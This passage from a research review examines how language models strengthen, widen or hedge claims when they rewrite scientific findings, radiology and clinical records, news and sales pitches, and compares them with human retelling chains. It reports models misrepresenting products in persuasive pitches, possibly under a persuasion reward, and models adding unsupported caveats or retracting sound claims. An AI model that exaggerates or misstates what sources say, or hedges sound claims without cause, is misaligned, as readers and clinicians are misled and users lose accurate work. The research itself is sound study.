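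None of these studies compares a persuasive rewrite with a neutral one while keeping everything else the same. El and Zou prompted even their untrained models to sell. The property study included descriptions that a model was told to make plain and unappealing, but it paired them with engaging listings by human writers, to check that participants could recognise good copy. A better experiment would give one model the same product reports, length limit and number of hops, and change only the purpose of the text. One group of chains would write advertisements, another would write neutral descriptions for a buyer's guide, and a third would write text meant to discourage customers from buying.

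The critical texts could show whether drift changes direction with the goal. If it does, the advertisements should overstate the product's strengths and the critical texts its faults, probably from the first hop. If the model's habits matter more, all three groups should move towards the same tone and level of confidence. If errors simply accumulate, the groups should lose claims at similar rates, with more losses in longer chains. Running each version for one, three and five hops would show how much the goal and the length of the chain each contribute, and whether a persuasive goal distorts the text more when several writers share it.

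Testing the effect of training would require a separate comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on pitches that customers preferred, one on pitches chosen at random, and one on pitches preferred by customers who could read the original description and reject unsupported claims. If only the first copy became less faithful, the reward for persuasion would be the likely cause. If the first two became equally less faithful, the cause would be the fine-tuning itself.

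Both experiments should count how many claims in each source become stronger, weaker or disappear, because outright deception is too rare to measure easily. If Llama's true rates of misrepresentation were 2.28 and 2.60 per cent, a standard test would need roughly 36,000 independent pitches from each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. El and Zou tested 1,024. Omissions and exaggerations are much more common than outright deception in advertising copy, so a far smaller experiment could show whether the goal affects them.

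## Whether rewriting makes claims stronger, and whether repetition adds to it

Several groups of researchers have measured how rewriting by language models changes the strength of claims in scientific findings, hospital records and news. In most of their tests, models made claims stronger more often than weaker. But some models had no such bias, and asking a model to check a text's claims could reverse it. Fewer researchers have tested whether repeated rewriting adds to the effect, and the answer seems to differ between kinds of text.

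### Certainty, scope and precision

A claim can become stronger in at least three ways:

- **More certainty:** "the device may cut headache days" becomes "the device cuts headache days".
- **Wider scope:** "some patients had fewer headaches" becomes "patients have fewer headaches".
- **More precision:** "roughly 40 patients" becomes "exactly 40 patients".

A summary can make a claim less certain while broadening its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give an example from a trial of two drugs that prevent blood clots. The abstract reported that aspirin led to more clots than enoxaparin within 90 days among patients who had a hip or knee operation for osteoarthritis. Llama 3.3 70B's summary said the study "suggests" that enoxaparin is more effective after hip and knee replacements. "Suggests" makes the claim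 less certain, but leaving out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period extends it to more people and a longer time.

Most of the evidence is about certainty and scope. Much less is about precision, which rewriting doesn't always increase. In the translated story about the lorry driver, for example, the car worth £50,000 became one worth "up to" £50,000.

### One rewrite of a finding or a radiology report

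Belem and colleagues studied certainty distortion, which is a change in either direction in how confidently a text expresses a claim. If c is the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, the change made by a rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues also report increases and decreases separately.

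Belem and colleagues had no direct way to measure c, so they used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. The model rated on a five-point scale which text stated the main finding with greater certainty, then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two ratings favoured different texts, they counted the result as a tie.

The judge was validated against verdicts from 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. These people often disagreed with each other, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human annotator, but that is a loose standard. Its mistakes could inflate the overall rates, because every verdict other than a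 tie counts as distortion. But random mistakes would push the ratio of increases to decreases towards 1, so they would not make increases outnumber decreases.

The source texts were 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, and the ratio of increases to decreases.

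| Model | Findings: paraphrase | Findings: news | Increases per decrease | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified | Increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 1.7 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 2.0 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
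| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B did each about equally often on scientific findings, and Llama mostly lowered certainty in the radiology sentences. Even a model with a clear bias makes many changes in the other direction. Of the news versions Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, 49.6 per cent were more certain than the source and about 25 per cent were less certain. Larger versions of the models also distorted certainty.

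A tentative sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so some imbalance could arise without any bias. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident findings. All models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the tentative findings and lowered the certainty of 20 to 50 per cent of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident. Limited room at the ends of the scale doesn't explain the imbalance for most models.

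Belem and colleagues then tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports. A model matched each claim or sentence in the source to its counterpart in the rewrite before the judge compared them. In the abstracts, 15.0 to 24.8 per cent of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. In the radiology reports, only 2.0 to 5.0 per cent changed. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not validated the matching procedure against human judgements.

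### Doubtful diagnoses in hospital records

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, report far higher rates for medical text. They used software rules to search 1,200 clinical documents and found 9,184 statements that attached a phrase such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of" to a diagnosis or other finding. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarised every document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

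With simple instructions, only 33 to 55 per cent of the findings appeared in the new texts. Of the findings that appeared, 38 to 45 per cent had become definite assertions and 1 to 2 per cent had become less certain. The versions for patients kept fewer findings than the summaries for clinicians and were less likely to keep the original degree of certainty.

About 35 per cent of the 9,184 statements were clear denials, such as "no evidence of" a disease, which expressed no doubt. The rates include these denials, so they don't measure the share of doubtful diagnoses that became definite. The extraction rules also produced errors. Two annotators with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted statements and found 82 per cent correct.

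Both medical experiments included Claude Haiku 4.5. Belem and colleagues found that it changed the certainty of 3.4 per cent of matched sentences in full radiology reports, while Du and colleagues found that it stated 42 to 45 per cent of the findings it kept as definite. Neither figure is a general rate for medical text. The documents and tasks differed, but much of the gap is probably due to what each study counted. Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence, even those that expressed no uncertainty, whereas Du and colleagues counted only statements with a listed phrase and chose documents that contained several degrees of certainty.

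### Research summaries that widen the conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee studied scope instead of certainty. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts then checked every source and summary for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **Generic statements** describe a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". The statement could be about some parents, most parents or all of them.
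- **Present-tense results** extend a finding beyond the people in the study, as when "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- **Recommendations** turn a result into advice, as when a therapy that helped patients becomes one that doctors should use.

They classed a text as broad if it contained any of these. The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. For full articles, which only three of the models summarised, the odds were 6.7 times as high.

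One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams, a period of 26 weeks and the patients' other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo. The abstract's conclusion was already confident, so a check only for removed hedges would not have caught these changes.

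Peters and Chin-Yee also recorded summaries that narrowed a conclusion, and broad summaries of narrow texts were far more common. But the raw counts make the difference look larger than it was, since most of the sources were narrow to begin with. Of the 100 medical abstracts that newer models summarised, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had broad ones. Their counts for a plain request to summarise give these rates:

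| Model | Narrow abstracts with a broad summary | Broad abstracts with a narrow summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

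The figures in the right-hand column are imprecise because they come from only 20 broad abstracts. But Llama and ChatGPT-4o clearly widened conclusions at a much higher rate than they narrowed them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both at about the same rate.

Llama 3.3 70B widened the scope of nearly nine in ten narrow abstracts when it summarized them. But when it rewrote single sentences in tests by Belem and colleagues, it was as likely to lower the certainty of a scientific finding as to raise it. Although the tasks differed, the results suggest that scope and certainty should be measured separately, because a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

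The coders agreed much more about scope (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95) than people do about certainty, probably because grammar marks tense and quantity. But the rules also catch changes that few readers would object to. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their results measure how faithful the summaries were to the originals, not whether they were true.

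### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues tested what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, which the results above don't cover. Over five rewrites, the distortion of scientific findings levelled off after the first, for both increases and decreases. For radiology sentences, the share that were more certain than the source rose by another 13 to 20 percentage points between the first rewrite and the fifth, while the share that were less certain stayed roughly flat. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of these sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five.

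Under the equal-risk model, with a 20 per cent risk at every hop, the affected share after five hops would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

If all the change happened at the first hop, the share would remain at 20 per cent. The measured share of 40 per cent lies between the two. To rise from 20 to 40 per cent in four hops, a net 7 per cent or so of the sentences still unaffected must be distorted at each hop. Later paraphrases therefore added to the distortion, but each at about a third of the rate of the first.

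The view that errors accumulate explains why the radiology figures kept rising, but its simplest form also predicts that decreases in certainty should build up, and they did not. A more specific version fits better. Removing a hedge usually makes a claim more certain, so a model that dropped words at random from heavily hedged text would mostly increase certainty, even if it had no preference for confident claims.

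An attractor explains the results for scientific findings more easily, because a text that reaches a model's usual level of certainty at the first hop should then stop changing. The models also tended to strengthen tentative findings and weaken some confident ones, which looks like movement towards a shared level. *Lost Before Translation* placed that level at moderate confidence, but it may be somewhat higher, since the models strengthened tentative texts more often than they weakened confident ones. To explain the radiology results, the same pull would have to work more slowly. Five hops are too few to show whether the rise would eventually stop, as an attractor predicts.

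Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology text has more hedges to lose. They counted 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words in the radiology sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings. This doesn't explain the difference on its own, because more hedges should also have produced more distortion at the first hop, and radiology had less. The judge may overlook small losses. If "may possibly represent pneumonia" became "may represent pneumonia" and then "represents pneumonia", the judge might score the first change as a tie and record an increase only after the second. Reporting the average score on the judge's five-point scale for each hop would help show whether sentences drift gradually in this way.

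### Twelve round trips through translation

*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how expressed certainty changes over longer chains. Models translated 600 BBC News articles into another language and back 12 times, in 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges became less common, and two kinds of marker became more common: factive markers, which present a statement as fact, and evidential markers, which indicate where information comes from.

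The rise in factive markers is evidence against the idea that models only drop words at random, because random losses should not make them more common. The increase in evidential markers is harder to interpret because some, such as "data show that", strengthen a claim, while others, such as "according to the minister", can distance the writer from it.

The articles also became more formal, with fewer active verbs and more nouns in place of verbs. This complicates the result for hedges. A translation that turns "prices may rise" into "the possibility of a price rise" removes the word "may" but keeps the doubt, so a count of hedges that left out such nouns could overstate the loss. Passive sentences also tended to lose the phrase that named who had acted. "The plan was rejected by the council" might become "the plan was rejected", which omits information but doesn't make the claim more certain.

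### Requests that make models more cautious

Some models weaken claims when the user asks them to check a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38 per cent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 per cent, whereas the older GPT-4o softened 15 per cent and retracted 0.2 per cent. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the paragraph, compared with 0.04 in the originals.

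How much caution the models added depended on the request. None of them added unsupported qualifications when the researchers asked only for polishing. The qualifications reappeared when the request was for scientific accuracy, even without any mention of reviewers, and the models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. These measures count only added caution, so they cannot show whether a model also deleted hedges while polishing. Still, the same models treated the same claims differently under different instructions, which supports the view that the writer's goal affects the direction of drift.

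Liao and colleagues also ran chains of three rounds. In one version, the model wrote a critical review of the paragraph in each round and revised the text to address it. In the other, it only polished the text. The table shows the share of the original claims retracted after each round.

| Model and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, review and revise | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
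| GPT-5.6 Sol, review and revise | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.5, review and revise | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, review and revise | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, polish only | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For the GPT models, most of the damage to the authors' claims came in the first round, and later rounds did not steadily add retractions. In the review chains, however, the number of unsupported qualifications per paragraph rose between the first and third rounds, and the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length.

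Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's most cautious single rewrites with the full papers. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and both considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. In one unnecessary change, the model cast doubt on a simplification that the paper's readability scores had confirmed. A justified retraction is still drift, but it may make the text more accurate. But when the students checked 60 qualifications that three models had added, both called 36 of them redundant.

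Criticism from another model can have a similar effect. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of agents wrote reports on 43 laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. Each laptop received one report from a team whose manager could send work back at most twice, and another from a team whose manager could only comment. The reports were about equally long, but those from teams whose manager could send work back contained 5.03 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 3.30 in the others.

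The difference in hedging appeared only after the manager intervened. First drafts in the two kinds of team had similar numbers of hedges, but second drafts had 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than the first drafts they replaced, even though a typical revision kept 88 per cent of the previous draft. Some of the added caution may have been justified, since another agent in the team checked claims against the product data and marked those it could not verify. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their list of hedges cannot distinguish justified doubt from evasion.

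*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine expressions of uncertainty from "performed" hesitancy, which was twice as common in text that models wrote freely as in human writing. A model could therefore add hedges without weakening its main claims.

### Belief, genre and training as causes

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they support and weaken those they oppose. They prompted models to state whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding and how certain they were, then compared the answers with the changes the models made. The rank correlation was about −0.1, which is too weak to support the idea and slightly in the opposite direction. The test covered only scientific findings, and a model's stated position may not reflect what influences its wording, but a strong and simple effect should still have appeared.

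Models may also fail to recognise some expressions of doubt. Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 500 short passages into five categories of certainty. It was right 78.4 per cent of the time, although it had more difficulty with "possible" than with plain denials. Yet the same model kept the original category for fewer than half of the findings that survived its rewrites. Because it can evidently recognise most expressions of uncertainty, Du and colleagues suspect that it puts fluency and brevity ahead of keeping them.

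Another proposed cause is genre. Science journalism often favours confident and striking language, while radiologists have established phrases for different degrees of doubt. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, asking for a news version instead of a paraphrase raised the rate of distortion in all five models, by 5.3 to 26.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini replaced the authors' first-person voice with openings such as "Researchers have" and used verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano, which was least affected by either task, mostly kept phrases such as "We find".

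Genre therefore seems to matter, but it cannot explain all of the changes. Models altered the certainty of 37.5 to 64.0 per cent of the findings when asked only to paraphrase them, and news articles that people wrote about the same findings changed certainty less often than the models' versions. Shorter wording does not fully explain the effect either, because the effect remained when Belem and colleagues compared texts of similar length.

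Preference training is harder to assess. Developers train models on judgements of which answers people prefer, and people may prefer answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident language appeared after such training, but that work studied question answering, not rewriting. Peters and Chin-Yee propose a similar cause because most of the newer models they tested widened conclusions more than older ones. They add that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, widened them less than most of the other new models. This is weak support because a model's release as a preview does not show how much preference training it had received.

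Newer models do not always sound more confident. GPT-6 Astra was the most cautious of the models that Liao and colleagues tested, and Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini. Training could make models sound either more confident or more cautious, depending on who or what judges their answers. Two AI reviewers scored the cautious paragraphs higher than the polished ones. When another model removed only the qualifications, they lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Four human readers, however, found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read. Training a model on scores from AI reviewers might therefore teach it to add caveats, but Liao and colleagues did not test this.

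### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most direct test of whether preference training leads models to remove hedges would be to have the same model paraphrase the same sentences before and after that training. Both versions would need enough instruction training to paraphrase reliably. If only the later version tended to remove hedges, preference training would be the likely cause.

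Separating the effects of genre and familiarity requires a different comparison. Scientific findings are general claims that may appear in a model's training data, while a radiology sentence describes a patient who does not appear there. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may replace the wording of familiar claims with phrases from their training data. Researchers could test this by taking real and invented findings, matched for length and number of hedges, and asking models to rewrite each one as a news story and as a technical report. More distortion in the real findings than in the invented ones would suggest an effect of familiarity, and more in the news stories than in the technical reports would suggest an effect of genre.

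Having models rewrite a tentative and a confident version of the same trial report could also show whether they favour confident wording or merely drop small words. A model that drops "certainly" as often as "possibly" would make the confident version less certain and the tentative one more certain, while one that favours confident wording would mostly drop "possibly".

Testing the effect of repetition calls for longer chains of paraphrases. A new experiment could choose scientific findings and radiology sentences with equal numbers of hedges and paraphrase each one 20 times in succession. If certainty still kept rising only in the radiology sentences, the number of hedges could not explain the difference.

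## Whether models distort more than people do

People distort messages too, so a high rate of drift in a model's rewrites is a reason to avoid models only if people would distort the same text less. Researchers have studied human retelling for about a century, but few have given people and models the same task, and the results of those comparisons conflict.

### Retelling a story from memory

The best-known experiments in which people passed a text along a chain were run in the 1910s by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who called the method serial reproduction and described it in his book *Remembering*. A participant read a text, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it down from memory. The next participant read only that version and did the same (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*). Bartlett's chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reprinted 1995) presents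 the experiments as a way to study the combined effect of changes by many individuals.

Bartlett's most famous source was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale about a young man who joins a war party of ghosts. The next morning he falls down, "something black" comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In one chain this became a "black thing" that rushed out, then a "great black thing" that flew out, and then his soul, which "fled black from his mouth". Later versions said only that his spirit had left the world. The last version mentioned neither the blackness nor the spirit, and said that the man died after a companion told him he would not.

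Most stories became shorter and more coherent as participants dropped odd details or replaced them with familiar ones. Participants also added explanations connecting events, and often a moral. Arguments lost their logical links and shrank to a statement of conventional opinion. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. Bartlett also noticed that one omission could lead to a series of connected changes in later versions, as happened in the simulated sales workflow.

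Bartlett published selected chains and no statistics, so his work shows what can happen to a story but not how often it happens. He conceded that the conditions of his experiments "very greatly favour abbreviation", as Ost and Costall note in *Misremembering Bartlett*. He also picked a story from an unfamiliar culture partly because he expected people to change it. Ost and Costall argue that his findings do not show that human memory is always unreliable.

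Comparing models with Bartlett's participants is also difficult because the participants had to remember the text, whereas a model has the previous version in its input as it writes. Comparing which details each loses may still be informative. *Lost Before Translation* followed 26 details of a 195-word news article through 100 rewrites by Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 rewrites. The names of people and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Bartlett's participants lost names early, but names such as Egulac and Kalama meant nothing to them, whereas the names in the news article were central to the story.

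### From the journal to the newspaper

Universities often turn journal articles into press releases, which journalists then turn into news. None of these writers has to work from memory. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original articles and 668 news stories.

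They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the article: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from correlations, and broader conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. In a claim about drinking wine and cancer risk, for example, "might increase" ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases".

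| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, the 81 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 70 to 93 per cent, and the 18 per cent figure has one of 9 to 27 per cent. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

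A third of the releases overstated the causal claim. Journalists then overstated 18 per cent of the claims that the releases had not, but 19 per cent of the stories based on an exaggerated release did not go beyond the article. Overall, 39 per cent of the stories overstated the claim, only slightly more than the share of releases that did. Most of the exaggeration therefore began in the releases.

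The study cannot fully show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because nobody assigned the releases at random. A press officer and a journalist may each read about a link between wine and cancer and write that wine causes cancer, even if neither reads the other's text. The same scientist may also have made bold remarks to both. The measure of exaggeration could add to the association too. The researchers compared every text with the journal article, so an unusually cautious article makes both the release and the news more likely to count as exaggerated.

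Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational, but point to other evidence that press releases are the main source of science news. The releases probably influenced the news, though the gap of 63 percentage points may overstate how much. Researchers could measure the effect directly by writing a cautious and an exaggerated release about the same study and randomly choosing which one each journalist receives.

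### People and ChatGPT retelling the same stories

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and an early version of ChatGPT, now obsolete, retold 116 short stories by members of the public. Both received the same instructions and retold each story three times in a chain.

ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in the first retelling and changed them little afterwards. People shortened them more gradually, but about 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in each human retelling were new. One story describes a lonely man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. His neighbours use work as an excuse to avoid his talk about politics. By the third human retelling, the wife was arguing with her husband about politics and preferred spending time with the grandson. ChatGPT kept closer to the plot,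 but in its first retelling it turned the excuse into a fact by writing that the neighbours declined to talk "due to work". It repeated this in both later retellings.

People did introduce more changes over the chain, but the experiment exaggerates their disadvantage. They read the story on one page and retold it on the next, so they again had to rely on memory. The instructions also asked for a retelling "in your own words", so a new concept is not necessarily an error. After a single retelling, ChatGPT's versions were shorter than the human ones and contained fewer concepts. Both people and ChatGPT kept the emotional tone of the stories stable. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of human chains, found that people preserved how surprising a story was even when they changed the surprising event.

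### Four arrangements of people and models

The largest comparison is by Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*. Their dataset, TransTrace, contains 700 chains of summaries based on more than 200 paragraphs from news, medicine, law, science and Wikipedia. They arranged the writers in four ways:

- five people in a row
- five summaries in a row by a model
- one person followed by one model
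- one model followed by one person

Each summary in the five-hop chains had to be 50 to 60 words long. The table gives the results for the human chains, five models and the two mixed arrangements, which used LLaMA3 8B. Lower scores are meant to be better on the first three measures, which Acharjee and colleagues devised. Higher scores are better on the other three, which are ROUGE (a count of shared words), BERTScore (a form of embedding similarity) and entailment by the source.

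| Writers | Hops | IDR | MPE | CHPI | ROUGE | BERTScore | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 0.243 | 0.066 | 0.543 | 0.248 | 0.621 | 0.457 |
| LLaMA3 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.701 | 0.735 |
| Mistral Saba | 5 | 0.113 | 0.092 | 0.297 | 0.407 | 0.795 | 0.703 |
| Compound Beta | 5 | 0.206 | 0.031 | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.626 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.184 | 0.053 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.681 | 0.663 |
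| Gemma | 5 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| Person, then LLaMA3 | 2 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.198 | 0.388 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| LLaMA3, then person | 2 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.181 | 0.399 | 0.755 | 0.819 |

Acharjee and colleagues take these results to mean that models can preserve meaning better than people over several summaries. But in their conclusion they write that model-only chains drift the most, which their table contradicts. How much one can conclude from the table depends on the three new measures.

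### Testing the three measures

The Information Degradation Rate (IDR) is the average change from one version to the next. For a source S₀ and n hops,

IDR = (1/n) Σ [1 − BERTScore(Sₕ₋₁, Sₕ)], for h from 1 to n.

In the paper's example, the source states that the SARS-CoV-2 virus causes COVID-19. The first rewrite keeps that meaning and has a BERTScore of 0.95. The second says that COVID-19 "stems from various viruses", and its BERTScore against the first is 0.78. The IDR is therefore (0.05 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.135.

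If a third writer copies the mistake word for word, that hop adds no change and the IDR falls to 0.09. If the third writer instead restores the original sentence, and its similarity to the mistaken one is again 0.78, the IDR rises to 0.16. A writer who repeats an error therefore gets a better score than one who corrects it, because only the first term of the sum involves the source.

Meaning Preservation Entropy (MPE) is meant to capture uncertainty about whether the facts survive. If pᵢ is the probability that fact i survives a given hop, then

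MPE = (1/n) Σ [−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ],

where the outer sum runs over the hops and the inner one over the facts. The example has two facts, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 after the first hop and 0.60 and 0.30 after the second, which gives an MPE of 0.397.

Suppose that the second rewrite had almost certainly lost both facts, each with a survival probability of 0.01. The MPE would drop to 0.109. If the second rewrite had instead kept both facts as well as the first did, the MPE would be 0.125, which is slightly worse. The term −p log p approaches zero both when a fact is sure to survive and when it is sure to be lost, so a text can have a low MPE without preserving its facts.

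The published values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Acharjee and colleagues say the probabilities are essentially BERTScores. The human chains have a BERTScore of 0.621, so a single fact would contribute about 0.30, but their reported MPE is only 0.066.

The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index (CHPI) compares every version with the source:

CHPI = (1/n) Σ [1 − P(S₀ entails Sₕ)].

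In the example, the entailment probability falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when the second rewrite gives influenza viruses as the cause, so the CHPI is (0.05 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.475. The CHPI is the most useful of the three because it measures distance from the source. But it barely changes when a rewrite omits details, because the source still entails the details that are left. In another of the paper's examples, the source says that Lionel Messi scored the winning goal in the 2022 World Cup final, and a later version says only that he helped Argentina win.

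Despite its name, the CHPI does not track how errors propagate. A chain that introduces one invented detail and repeats it four times can score the same as one that introduces five different invented details. The entailment column is not independent confirmation, because it equals 1 minus the CHPI in every row except LLaMA3's, where it differs by 0.001.

### What remains of the result

The main comparison is fair in length, since it sets chains of five people against chains of five model summaries. Every model had a lower CHPI than the people did, and even Qwen2.5, the worst model on this measure, was 0.21 lower. This supports the conclusion that the model chains contained less material unsupported by the source, but not the broader conclusion that they preserved meaning better. Every model also had a better BERTScore than the people did, though Compound Beta's lead was only 0.005, and three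 of the five models shared fewer words with the source than people did.

The table gives no margins of error, and Acharjee and colleagues acknowledge that other people or prompts could produce different results. A summary of a legal case by someone without legal training is weak evidence of how a lawyer would summarize it. The automatic entailment check may also have scored human summaries lower for clumsy grammar.

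The mixed chains are not comparable with the others because they have only two hops. The first summary usually changes a paragraph most, and it makes up half of a two-hop average but only a fifth of a five-hop one. If the first hop changed the text by 0.40 and each later one by 0.08, the IDR would be 0.24 after two hops and 0.144 after five. The changes per hop are invented, but the resulting IDRs are close to LLaMA3's actual scores in mixed chains and alone, so chain length could explain the whole difference.

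Length could also explain why the mixed chains had less unsupported material than those by LLaMA3 alone. Acharjee and colleagues attribute this result to the complementary strengths of people and models. A fairer comparison would use LLaMA3's chains after their second hop.

They also report a marked asymmetry between the two mixed arrangements and suggest that a model can restore content a person left out. But the arrangement in which the person wrote last did better on four of the six measures, and most of the differences are small. The data processing inequality also implies that the model could only guess at information missing from the summary.

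### The certainty of human science news

People seem to preserve a finding's level of certainty better than models do. Belem and colleagues tested how five models rewrote scientific findings as news, then applied the same judge to news sentences that people had written about those findings. The human sentences differed in certainty from the original in 23.9 per cent of cases, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 per cent for the models.

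Belem and colleagues say this is not a controlled comparison. The human sentences came from real news, so they may reflect extra context, editorial goals and conventions that the models' task did not include. A journalist may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, while the model saw only one sentence. Pairing news sentences with findings could also favour journalists, because a sentence that changed a finding beyond recognition would be hard to match to it. The text pairs used to validate the judge all came from the models' tasks.

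Results for human writers also depend on what researchers count. The 23.9 per cent covers changes in either direction, while Sumner and colleagues counted only overstated causal claims, which they found in 39 per cent of news stories about correlational research. Neither figure suggests that people reliably preserve careful claims, but a gap of at least 20 points between people and every model is large enough to take seriously. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the gap also fits the findings of Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared model summaries with both expert digests and the original texts.

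### Losing claims and strengthening them

The two sets of results would be compatible if people lose or replace more of a text's content while models strengthen a larger share of the claims they keep. Suppose a report contains 100 claims. A person might keep 50 and strengthen 10 of those, while a model might keep 80 and strengthen 32. The model's version would be more complete, but 40 per cent of its claims would be too strong, compared with 20 per cent in the human version.

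This is only a hypothesis, and differences in skill could also explain the results. People did badly in TransTrace, where they were participants in an experiment, and well in the comparison by Belem and colleagues, where they were news writers. Skilled writers may be better than models at preserving content and certainty. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists' summaries scored slightly higher overall than those by three models, though not in every category, and Claude Sonnet came close to the specialists. Each summary was a single step, so the study cannot show how experts would do in a chain.

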